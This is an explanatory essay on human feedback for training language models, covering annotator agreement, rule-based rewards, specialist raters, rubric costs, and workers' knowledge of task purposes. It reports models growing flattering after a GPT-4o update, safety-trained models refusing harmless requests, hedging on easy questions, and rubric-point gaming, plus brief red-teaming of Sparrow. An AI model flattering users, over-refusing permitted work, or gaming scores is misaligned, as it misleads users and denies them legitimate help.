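Each comparison now had two options, so chance agreement was 50%. On the subset that the researchers had labelled most, annotators agreed with them 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Annotators agreed with researchers on an estimated 73% of comparisons across the whole training set.

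Taking a majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone, researcher or annotator, independently picked the better summary 83% of the time, any two people would agree on about 72% of comparisons, and a majority of three annotators would agree with a researcher on about 78%. The real figures are close to these, so the annotators probably shared few mistakes that the researchers didn't also make. Mistakes common to both groups wouldn't show up in this comparison.

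OpenAI still collected only one label for most comparisons, because it wanted to cover as many as possible. The reward model got worse when the researchers dropped labels that annotators had given with low confidence, and it didn't improve when they dropped the annotators who agreed least with the researchers. Mediocre labels were therefore worth keeping once OpenAI had paid for them, though that doesn't mean buying them was better than buying good ones.

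### Annotators who had to guess the use

Summaries have an obvious use, but OpenAI's customers could ask its models for anything. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. It tested whether they recognised sensitive text, ranked responses as the researchers did, and wrote careful replies to sensitive requests. It kept the team small so the researchers could stay in close contact with the contractors.

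The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group may have had easier comparisons, and OpenAI had designed the screening test mainly to find people who would notice harmful text. Still, these figures are no evidence that screening made annotators more consistent.

OpenAI's contractors couldn't see how a response would be used. OpenAI first asked them to mark responses that were "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about use. For example, toxic text that can hurt someone when it comes from a chatbot might help to train a filter that detects toxicity. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether a response contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The question about a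 customer assistant gave contractors an imaginary use, so they didn't have to guess, but that use didn't fit every customer. Only about 8% of the requests in one dataset were chats, and nearly half asked the model to generate text.

Clear instructions could also do harm. OpenAI told contractors to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, and the finished model sometimes hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly to blame, which would mean it gave every contractor the same bias.

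### Anthropic's bet on volume

Anthropic deliberately tried the opposite approach for the assistant described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its researchers hoped that varied data and "the 'wisdom of the crowd'" would give as good a return as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, and chose workers by the quality of their writing rather than by whether their labels matched the researchers' own.

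Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. The company later relied on about 30 regular workers, along with a larger pool who mostly tried to provoke harmful responses. The regular workers wrote the requests themselves, so they knew what they wanted from the assistant. They also knew that they were training it, since their instructions explained how to avoid "teaching the AI any sort of bad behavior". The main things they lacked were a strict standard and knowledge of the many subjects they asked about.

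The workers' preference for responses with dead links looks more stubborn given the instructions available to them. On an extra page linked from the task, Anthropic warned workers that the assistant couldn't use the internet and often invented websites, and that they should treat any link with great suspicion. Some workers may never have opened the page, and Anthropic may have added it after many of the choices were made. But a developer who hopes to correct a shared bias cheaply by telling annotators about it can't assume that a line in the instructions will be enough.

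How Anthropic paid workers affected how much they produced. About half of the regular workers came from Mechanical Turk and were paid per task. The rest came from the freelancing site Upwork, where Anthropic could easily pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80% to 85% of each week's comparisons, at least four times as many per person as the Upwork workers. They signed up for more work, and their pay rewarded quick conversations. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, but they don't compare the accuracy of the two groups' labels.

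Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons, two and a half times as many as the summarisation project. Careless work doesn't fully explain the workers' low agreement with the researchers. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, those who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because it was harder to say which response was better, so paying for agreement would have encouraged workers to ask easy questions.

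The reward models trained on this data worked well. Anthropic didn't build a smaller, carefully checked dataset for comparison, so it's unknown which approach would have worked better.

### One rule at a time

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided the standard for its chatbot Sparrow into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Each participant saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had.

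To test this method, the researchers asked other participants to provoke any kind of harm and listed the specific rules as examples in the instructions. These participants were less likely to produce violations of a given rule than people who had been assigned it. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which few people think of as a harm. As with the dead links, mentioning a problem in the instructions was less effective than asking about it directly.

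New raters then judged all of these conversations against every specific harm rule and against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. Among the early projects, this comes closest to a fair test of a standard, because both kinds of rule were applied to the same conversations. However, it measured only agreement, and the 0.53 comes from combining the answers to many questions into one verdict.

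*Safe RLHF* (2023) found a similar pattern with just two questions. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time about which response was more helpful and 67% about which was safer, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference. They also agreed more with the researchers when they judged the two qualities separately.

The written rules also helped the software. DeepMind trained one model to predict whether a conversation broke a rule it was given, and another to predict only whether the conversation was unsafe. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the model with the rules gave the rule-breaking conversation the higher risk score 85% of the time, against 77% for the other model. With half the training data, it still did so 81% of the time. Both models learned from the same human labels, so better labels can't explain the gap. The models also had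 different designs, so the wording of the rules may not explain all of it.

A list of rules only covers what its writers thought of. DeepMind found harms outside its specific rules because it also asked people to look for harm in general. At least 19 of the 566 conversations in which people did this contained a kind of harm that none of the rules mentioned.

### Why the early projects can't be ranked

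| Project | Annotators | Standard | Volume | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | At least 36 contractors | Detailed criteria and regular feedback | 64,832 comparisons | 73% to 77% with researchers |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors | Detailed instructions, with answers to questions | Rankings for 33,207 training requests | 73% with each other |
| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | About 30 regular workers and a larger pool | Mostly the workers' own idea of "helpful" and "harmful" | About 162,000 comparisons | 63% with researchers |
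| Sparrow, 2022 | Paid study participants | 23 rules, one at a time | 14,576 conversations that tested rules, and about 50,000 sets of responses to compare | Alpha of 0.53 between raters |

The first and third rows are not an experiment. If the researchers were always right and all errors were random, a label with 63% accuracy would carry less than a quarter as much information as one with 77%, and Anthropic's volume, though two and a half times as large, wouldn't make up for the difference.

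But the two percentages describe different tasks. Anthropic's workers compared replies in conversations about anything they liked, while OpenAI's compared short summaries of Reddit posts. Even within the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest, a wider range than the gap between the two companies' figures. OpenAI also left out comparisons on which either person had no preference, which makes agreement look higher.

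The annotators' roles also differed. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI wanted extension and Anthropic mostly wanted evidence, so agreement with researchers made sense as a target only for OpenAI. To compare the two groups properly, both would have to judge the same responses, and ideally a third party would decide who was right.

### When safety instructions were too vague

OpenAI later had problems when it left annotators to interpret a safety policy. In a 2024 paper on rule-based rewards, Tong Mu and colleagues at the company explain that annotators without precise instructions fall back on their own views, and that models trained on the resulting data can become overcautious or judgemental. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country. The annotators meant well,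 but nothing in the standard or the context had prompted them to consider where the user lived.

Correcting such data means labelling it again, and the policy may change before the work is finished. Mu and colleagues therefore wrote the policy as short true-or-false statements about a reply, such as that it refuses the request or judges the user. A language model grader estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The system adds up these estimates, weighted so that replies that follow the policy score higher than those that break it. During training, OpenAI added this score to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model. People labelled only about 500 replies, which the researchers used to check and adjust the grader.

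The model trained with written rules scored 97.1 on a 100-point measure that combined avoiding unsafe replies with not refusing harmless requests. A model trained on human safety labels scored 91.7; it was very safe but refused too many harmless requests. The test measured how well the models followed OpenAI's own policy, which favoured a method built from that policy. Still, OpenAI wanted its policy followed here, and revising a written rule is much cheaper than replacing thousands of labels.

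### Users who liked being flattered

In April 2025, OpenAI learned that feedback from users can mislead, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update within days. If annotators' main problem were their distance from users, users should give the best feedback, because they know what they meant by the question and, sometimes, whether the answer worked.

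OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. One, as Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, was an extra reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its own account, published that May, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable responses.

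A made-up example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 3 points ahead. If the developer adds the ratings at a quarter of their full weight, the candid reply still leads by 0.25 points. At half weight, the flattering reply leads by 0.5 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery in every such conversation.

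Users had plenty of context, but nobody had given them a standard for rating replies. A thumbs-up can mean that the answer was correct, that it was kind, or that the user was in a good mood. Users also tend to rate a reply before they know whether its advice was good, as the simulated shoppers did when they rated an assistant too early. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

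Some of the testers whose job was to judge the model's behaviour noticed the problem before launch and told OpenAI that the new version felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway, because its standard tests looked good and a trial with a small share of users had gone well. One episode with several causes can't show how much the ratings contributed, and OpenAI says such ratings are useful in general. But the episode makes it hard to argue that firsthand experience of a system is enough to make someone's feedback good.

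Better feedback forms might help a little. Frik and colleagues examined 32 AI products that asked users for feedback and found that the forms were often hard to find and used unclear terms. A thumbs-up can mean, among other things, that an answer was accurate or that it was pleasant. A form could ask about each separately, though that wouldn't help users who can't tell whether an answer is accurate.

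### Hiring specialists

As models took on harder work, developers began to recruit annotators qualified to judge it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a public dataset that the chipmaker NVIDIA built with such annotators. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on the dataset, which contains 40,476 comparisons. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge text that wasn't in English. They could search the web but not use AI, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

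The reported agreement is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and data filtering, but the filtering alone could explain a figure this high. Three to five people judged each comparison on a six-point scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. NVIDIA kept only the three answers closest to each other, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart.

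If five people chose at random, at least three would favour the same response, and any three who did would be close enough on this scale to pass the filter. Keeping the three closest answers would produce a weighted kappa of between 0.8 and 0.9, even though none of the five had read anything. The real annotators didn't answer at random, but the kappa doesn't measure how good they were. It was also nearly the same for the science and code specialists as for the general annotators.

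The performance of models trained on the data is better evidence. Reward models trained on it beat earlier ones by about 10 points on two standard tests, so the labels clearly contained useful information. It is less clear how much of the gain came from using specialists, since the dataset was also more than four times the size of its predecessor and covered harder tasks. NVIDIA didn't have general annotators judge the specialist items, a comparison that would have shown how much the specialists' degrees mattered.

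### Writing the knowledge down

A developer can ask specialists to write down what a good response must contain, instead of asking them to judge every response. OpenAI used this method for HealthBench, a medical chatbot test released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, written by 262 physicians who between them have practised in 60 countries. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the final score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

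A physician's rubric for the 74-year-old who takes lisinopril and a water tablet, and asks about ibuprofen, might look like this.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with these two drugs can injure the kidneys | +9 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor before taking it | +5 |
| Says that ibuprofen is fine for a few days | −8 |

Response B, which only suggests asking a pharmacist, gets 5 of 14 points, or 36%. Response A calls the drug fine and scores below zero. A response with the warning and the advice scores 100%. A crowdworker or a model can apply this rubric without knowing any pharmacology, what the product is for, or why the user's age matters. The physician has already used that knowledge to choose the criteria and their weights, so the grader only has to check whether certain statements appear.

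However, the grader can't use knowledge that the physician left out. Suppose a response gives the warning, recommends asking a pharmacist, and suggests naproxen in the meantime. A pharmacist would object at once because naproxen belongs to the same family of drugs and carries the same danger, but the response would get full marks. Sparrow's 19 unforeseen harms are a real example of the same gap.

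Rubrics can also hide disagreement between experts. The psychiatrists who disagreed about how plainly a chatbot must state its limits would have written different criteria, and a model applying either version would look consistent. Any mistake in the rubric biases every score that depends on it. If a developer trains a model on those scores, the model will learn to include whatever earns points, whether or not it helps the user.

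Model graders seem fairly good at applying a standard that somebody else has written. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own choices, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses using materials much like the model grader's. The grader's scores agreed with the crowdworkers' average with an alpha of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for individual crowdworkers against the average of the others. The researchers tended to side with the model when they reviewed cases where it and people disagreed. Because they had also designed the test, this may be better evidence that the model applied their standard correctly than that the standard was right.

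Agreement between AI graders is no better evidence of accuracy than agreement between people. Gehrmann had language models judge whether summaries were faithful to the original article. Two of the most capable models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time. Yet an older, much less general model predicted the human verdicts better than any of them, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.50 for the best of the others. The general models had the instructions, but the older model had been trained on human labels for this task, so it had also learned how people applied those instructions.

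### What a fixed budget buys

Public figures on pay are patchy, and most cover wages rather than what developers pay the companies that supply annotators. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that a contractor for Google paid raters in the United States from $16 an hour, or $21 for those with more specialised knowledge. Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to AI developers, said that autumn that it paid around $85 an hour on average. At the top end, Multimodal RewardBench offered its experts $250.

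The time each judgement takes matters as much as the hourly rate. OpenAI's 64,832 summary comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours", and each thousand hours adds a little under a minute per comparison. Newer tasks are longer. The average conversation in NVIDIA's dataset, including its two responses, is about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 English words, and takes around four minutes just to read. Five minutes is therefore fast for such an item, and fifteen would leave time to check some facts.

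The table shows how many judgements $100,000 in wages would buy at each rate.

| Hourly pay | Cost at 5 minutes each | Judgements at 5 minutes | Judgements at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | $1.33 | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| $21 | $1.75 | 57,000 | 19,000 |
| $85 | $7.08 | 14,100 | 4,700 |
| $250 | $20.83 | 4,800 | 1,600 |

Most of these costs fit Lambert's estimate that a human preference costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten. Lambert estimates that an AI preference costs less than one cent, so the same budget would buy at least ten million AI preferences.

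Having several people judge each item further reduces the number of items a budget can cover. NVIDIA kept three judgements for each of its 40,476 comparisons, or about 121,000 in total. At fifteen minutes each, these would cost roughly $490,000 in wages at $16 an hour, or $2.6 million at $85, not counting the judgements NVIDIA discarded. These figures are illustrative, since the company's actual rates and times may have been quite different.

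A professional at $85 costs about five times as much as a general rater at $16, and an expert at $250 costs nearly sixteen times as much. In the earlier example, with a budget of 50, informed annotators were the better choice at ten times the crowd's price but the worse choice at fifteen times, so real prices alone can't show whether specialists are worth the money. A developer can only find out by having both groups judge some of the same items.

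The same prices help explain the appeal of rubrics. If an expert at $250 an hour needs half an hour to write one, $100,000 pays for 800 rubrics, compared with 4,800 quick comparisons. But the developer can use a rubric to score every response that any later model gives to the same question, for perhaps a few cents each, whereas a comparison covers only two responses. The developer would be wise to spend some of the savings on experts who read a sample of the high-scoring responses without looking at the rubric, since they are the ones who would notice the naproxen.

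## What data workers report about working without the purpose

Developers' records describe annotators mostly through their agreement rates and pay. Researchers and journalists have interviewed annotators, their managers and their clients to learn what annotators know about the systems they shape. These interviews can show how a label goes wrong, but not how often, because they only include people who were willing to talk. For the Data Workers' Inquiry, nineteen workers in six countries, including Venezuela and Germany, have researched their own workplaces with their colleagues.

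### Annotators who knew the product

*Whose AI Dream?* (2022), by Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, draws on interviews with 25 annotators in India, 10 people who manage annotation in countries such as Kenya and Nepal, and 12 practitioners who use the labels. Most of the annotators marked up images for driverless cars, and they knew this because employers had used the connection to recruit them. One company asked an applicant which self-driving cars he liked. Others made applicants write short computer programs, which none of the annotators needed to do in the job.

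Once hired, they heard little more about AI. Their initial training, usually two weeks, covered the labelling tools and tasks such as drawing boxes around pedestrians. Each new project was supposed to begin with a few days of training on the client's rules, but companies in a hurry sometimes skipped this, and annotators who joined midway learned by watching the person next to them. As a result, they knew roughly what the labels were for but often didn't know all of the client's rules.

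One annotator said this led the client to reject his work. He had labelled the grass beside roads but hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction that the guidelines didn't mention. The two can be hard to tell apart in a photograph. He also thought the distinction was sometimes pointless, because the car would keep 30 centimetres away from any object it detected and so would never get near the grass or gravel where there was a fence. His superiors treated this as laziness.

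He may have been wrong about the fence, since the client might have wanted gravel labelled everywhere to train its software to identify gravel. But annotators' questions went up through team leads and rarely reached clients, so he had no way to find out. The client also had little reason to write better rules, because annotators redid rejected work on top of their daily targets, without overtime pay.

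Milagros Miceli and colleagues had earlier seen a similar hierarchy at annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, where managers passed down clients' categories and annotators mostly took them as given. One of the Indian annotators, however, said that she put objects that fitted no category into "no class" because the client liked it, but that this didn't make it right.

Clients' opinions of annotators help explain why so little information passes from annotators to clients. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 people who commission data work on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. These requesters often had untested ideas about who the workers were, screened them with improvised tests, and tended to mention them only as "bad actors" who might corrupt the data. A client who sees annotators this way is unlikely to ask them whether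 the gravel rule makes sense.

### Guessing from the data

Other annotators don't know what product their work is for. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigated Appen, an Australian company that says it has a million workers, in a report the Pulitzer Center republished as *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). The reporters found that US military agencies awarded Appen contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, and that two of these contracts mentioned the Somali language.

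Ismail (not his real name), who had left Somalia as a child, transcribed Somali audio for Appen while living in a refugee camp in Kenya. He and his friends asked one another what the recordings were for but never worked it out. In one clip, somebody might be talking in a market, and in the next, somebody might be worried about security in the city. Nobody has shown that his transcripts went to the military, and Appen didn't respond to the reporters' requests for comment.

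Ismail's job was to type exactly what he heard, so knowing the client probably wouldn't have made him more accurate. He had trouble with muffled sentences and sometimes replayed them three or four times, because Appen sent back work with mistakes. Hearing the clips in order might have helped with those sentences, but the help would have come from context rather than from knowing the client.

In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) describes guessing at a task's purpose and then refusing to continue. Kauffman had enjoyed marking whales, cranes and tortoises in aerial and satellite images for GeoHIVE, a requester on Mechanical Turk. Several years later, the instructions changed to marking border crossings, and the examples showed footpaths and single tyre tracks in a desert. Kauffman tried to believe that the images would help people who needed water, but stopped after a few sets. Kauffman and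 other workers then found that GeoHIVE's owner, Maxar, had contracts with the US Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. Kauffman never learned what the border images were for.

The guess could easily have affected the labels if Kauffman had carried on. A worker who thinks the images will guide rescuers has a reason to mark every faint track, while one who thinks they will help catch migrants has a reason to skip a few. A requester who doesn't state the purpose may therefore get labels shaped by workers' different guesses.

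Secrecy also surrounds work on chatbots. *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), describes a 2024 investigation that found workers in East Africa and South Asia had unknowingly helped build AI systems used to suppress dissent in Russia. Reporters who later investigated Mindrift, a company in a field where workers correct and shape the answers of models like ChatGPT, told GIJN they had come to see the secrecy as deliberate. Some people who do this kind of work have graduate degrees, so a developer can hire experts without telling them what their work is for.

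### The Project Maven images

In 2017 Google agreed to build software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to help Air Force analysts sort through drone video and choose targets. The software first had to learn to tell apart objects such as buildings and trees. That October, Google sent satellite images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a crowdwork company later renamed Figure Eight, according to emails obtained by The Intercept (2019). Results came quickly over the next month as engineers wrote better guidelines.

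Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role in an interview in September 2018. He said that the workers hadn't known they were working for Google or for the military, and that this was not unusual. Customers could reveal who they were, but most stayed anonymous. A former worker said that workers usually got some reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product "to help machines recognize it", but not the name of the company receiving the data. Workers on such jobs therefore knew the technical purpose but not the client or the eventual use.

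When Google's own staff found out about Maven, several quit and others challenged the company openly, and Google announced that it wouldn't renew the work after the initial phase. Pleskow said he knew of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers. That is weak evidence that they didn't mind, because they were scattered across countries such as Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia and had few ways to object. When The Intercept asked whether crowdworkers were still contributing to Maven, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which didn't reply.

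Nothing in this account suggests that secrecy made the labels worse. Someone can outline a building without knowing that an analyst may later click on it to look for a target, and a clearer standard apparently improved the results. Maven strongly supports the view that workers have a right to know the purpose of their work, but it is poor evidence that telling them improves the data.

### Google's raters and unfamiliar subjects

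Raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that Google pays to evaluate AI answers, knew they were judging Google's Gemini chatbot, but sometimes knew nothing about the subject of the answers. Until December 2024, they could skip a prompt if they lacked essential expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report on internal guidance, quotes the new rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters had to judge the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was outside their knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and needed a special consent form.

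One rater objected that skipping had been a way to pass the prompt to someone better able to rate it. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure performance. A spokesperson added that the change needn't affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood.

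Google's point about format is fair, since a rater with no medical training can judge whether an answer about ibuprofen is clearly laid out. If raters skip everything they don't know, the hardest subjects may also get the fewest ratings. The old rule also depended on annotators admitting ignorance, which they seldom do.

The argument that relies on aggregating ratings is much weaker. If most raters can't tell a dangerous answer from a safe one and score both on their layout, the average will reflect layout too. The notes about missing knowledge could prevent this, but only if somebody uses them to discount those ratings or send the prompt to a specialist. GlobalLogic had some "super raters", most with master's or doctoral degrees, so somebody better qualified was probably available for some prompts.

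Raters could also fill gaps in their knowledge by asking one another, as the Indian annotators did in WhatsApp groups. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic banned its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members used them to send out a survey about pay and conditions. It later forbade content moderators from asking each other too many questions, while still expecting 97% accuracy. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that the raters were employees of Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, and that Hitachi was responsible for their working conditions.

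Content moderators apply a company's policy, so they need some way to find out what it means in hard cases, and a ban on discussion makes that harder. The company could defend the ban as a way to keep ratings independent, but the timing makes the union campaign a likelier motive than data quality.

### Why employers say so little

The simplest reason for this secrecy is that rivals who saw a company's instructions to annotators would learn what it is trying to build. But the secrecy also means that outsiders can't check whether a finished model behaves as those instructions specified, as Lambert notes. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, but not exactly how this translates into data collection.

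Military clients also have security reasons for secrecy. When the Bureau's reporters sent freedom of information requests about Appen to several US military units, one unit returned 720 pages, all entirely blacked out. Nine former Appen managers said that the details of its military projects were closely guarded. One of them, who had run teams of Somali workers, didn't always know why a client wanted the data and couldn't get answers when a project made him uneasy. Appen also built a catalogue of datasets to sell, so some workers may have finished labelling before there was a buyer, when nobody could have told them the final use.

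Explaining a task's purpose also takes up paid time, and crowdwork is cheap and fast partly because workers get minimal context and little or no training. Companies may have another financial motive for withholding information. A report summarised by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre alleges that technology companies are secretive in order to distance themselves from their legal and ethical obligations to workers.

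Finally, some requesters fear that telling workers more about a task will spoil their answers. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who design crowdwork tasks involving material such as hate speech and violence. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in universities, all but one in the United States. The study is about warning workers of distressing content, not telling them the purpose, but some of the designers' worries apply to both. One designer described a task that collected concerns about a sensitive topic as gathering opinions about a computer system, so as not to prime people. Another fear, from the formal models of voting, is that annotators who know the stakes will exaggerate to get their way.

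### How task designers decide

Task designers improvised their decisions about disclosure. When planning a task, they guessed how much distress workers could tolerate. One assumed that people who spend their days online would be hardened to it, and another went through the material with a research team to agree on a threshold. In the task description, some explicitly warned about hate speech, while others thought it enough to list keywords such as "toxicity". One told workers they could leave at any time without it counting against them, although anyone who left early lost their pay.

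After a task ran, designers looked for signs of harm in the results, such as short, vague answers or people dropping out. Some read workers' comments, and one learned from them that a task had given somebody post-traumatic stress. Another had stopped asking for comments because they believed workers exaggerate.

Few designers had anyone checking these decisions. One company's quality department reviewed every task before launch, but a designer at another company said ignoring its guidelines would have no consequences. University ethics boards had exempted the academics' projects from their stricter rules. So what workers learned depended heavily on who wrote the task.

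The designers also disagreed about how disclosure affects the data. Several thought that prepared workers give better answers, and one had seen more short, vague replies after failing to warn workers properly. Others expected warnings to bias responses, or to shrink the pool of workers and delay the project. Qian and colleagues recorded these beliefs but didn't test them, and a designer whose deadline depends on recruiting quickly isn't a neutral judge of whether warnings do harm.

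### Better labels and the right to know

One argument for telling annotators how their work will be used is that informed annotators produce better labels. The interviews make this plausible, but they can't show how large the effect is, because nobody compared the same work with and without the information. Of the twelve practitioners in *Whose AI Dream?*, only one worked for a company that regularly told annotators how their labels had improved its model, and no one measured whether this helped. In the experiment with cancer images, telling people the purpose clearly increased how much work they did but had little effect on their accuracy.

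The workers' examples fit that result. The grass labels were rejected because of an unwritten rule, and the problem with Gemini's raters was a lack of expertise. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems of data workers in the United States, and these too are mostly about the standard. It is surprisingly hard to find a case where a worker mislabelled an item because they didn't know who the client was.

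The other argument is that people are entitled to know what they are helping to build. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labellers Association, told the Bureau's reporters that workers may later discover that a project endangered others or went against their morals, and then keep blaming themselves. The sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept that such knowledge is "a basic dimension of democracy". If they are right, workers should be told even if it doesn't improve the labels, and a finding that disclosure made the labels slightly worse wouldn't settle the question.

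Agreeing not to know a client's name is different from agreeing to help with whatever the client does. An employer could argue that crowdworkers know a job is anonymous when they accept it. That argument has some force for workers with other options, but less for Kauffman, who was ill, needed to work from home, and had found no other employer that offered it.

Annotators need different information to do the work well than to decide whether to take part, and a company could provide one kind without the other. An annotator of road images would work better with an explanation of how the car uses the edge of the road, but wouldn't need the manufacturer's name. The Maven workers needed to know that their work was for military drones to decide whether to take part, but knowing this wouldn't have helped them outline a building.

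Information that might bias an answer should come after the answer, but workers need to know what a job involves before they can consent to it. As a compromise, one of the designers suggested describing the subject in general terms beforehand and holding back only the details that might sway responses.

Kauffman proposes a simpler option, which is to let workers opt out of work on weapons or surveillance. Platforms already ask workers what phones they own and what music they like, and use the answers to decide which tasks to show them. An opt-out would reveal nothing about any particular project, so it largely answers the security objection. But it would depend on clients classifying their tasks honestly and on somebody tracking datasets that are later resold.

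### Who is left after people refuse

If workers can refuse, some will, and those who remain may judge differently. Munir and colleagues describe a study of Twitter posts by vulnerable people in Chicago, in which members of the community marked more posts as aggressive than student annotators did because they wanted to protect their neighbours. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of 100 annotators come from the community, and that 80% of them and 40% of the others call a post aggressive. The overall share is then 56%. If 30 of the 40 learn that the labels are for a police surveillance system and leave, the share falls to 46%, so the majority label changes to "not aggressive" even though no annotator has changed their judgment.

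A project can also lose expertise when workers refuse. Kauffman's geology training was useful for reading aerial images. People who have fled a war may be the best available people to transcribe the languages spoken there, and the least willing to work for one of the armies involved. Some designers in the study by Qian and colleagues already worried about losing the people they most needed. One chose not to limit a task to workers who had agreed to see sensitive material, because the task needed people who would be sensitive to it.

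Secrecy doesn't remove this problem, because people who guess the purpose can leave anyway, as Kauffman did. The requester then sees only that a worker has stopped, and can't tell whether the reason was the purpose, boredom, or better pay elsewhere. With an explicit opt-out, the platform could at least tell the requester how many people had declined and which countries or language groups they came from.
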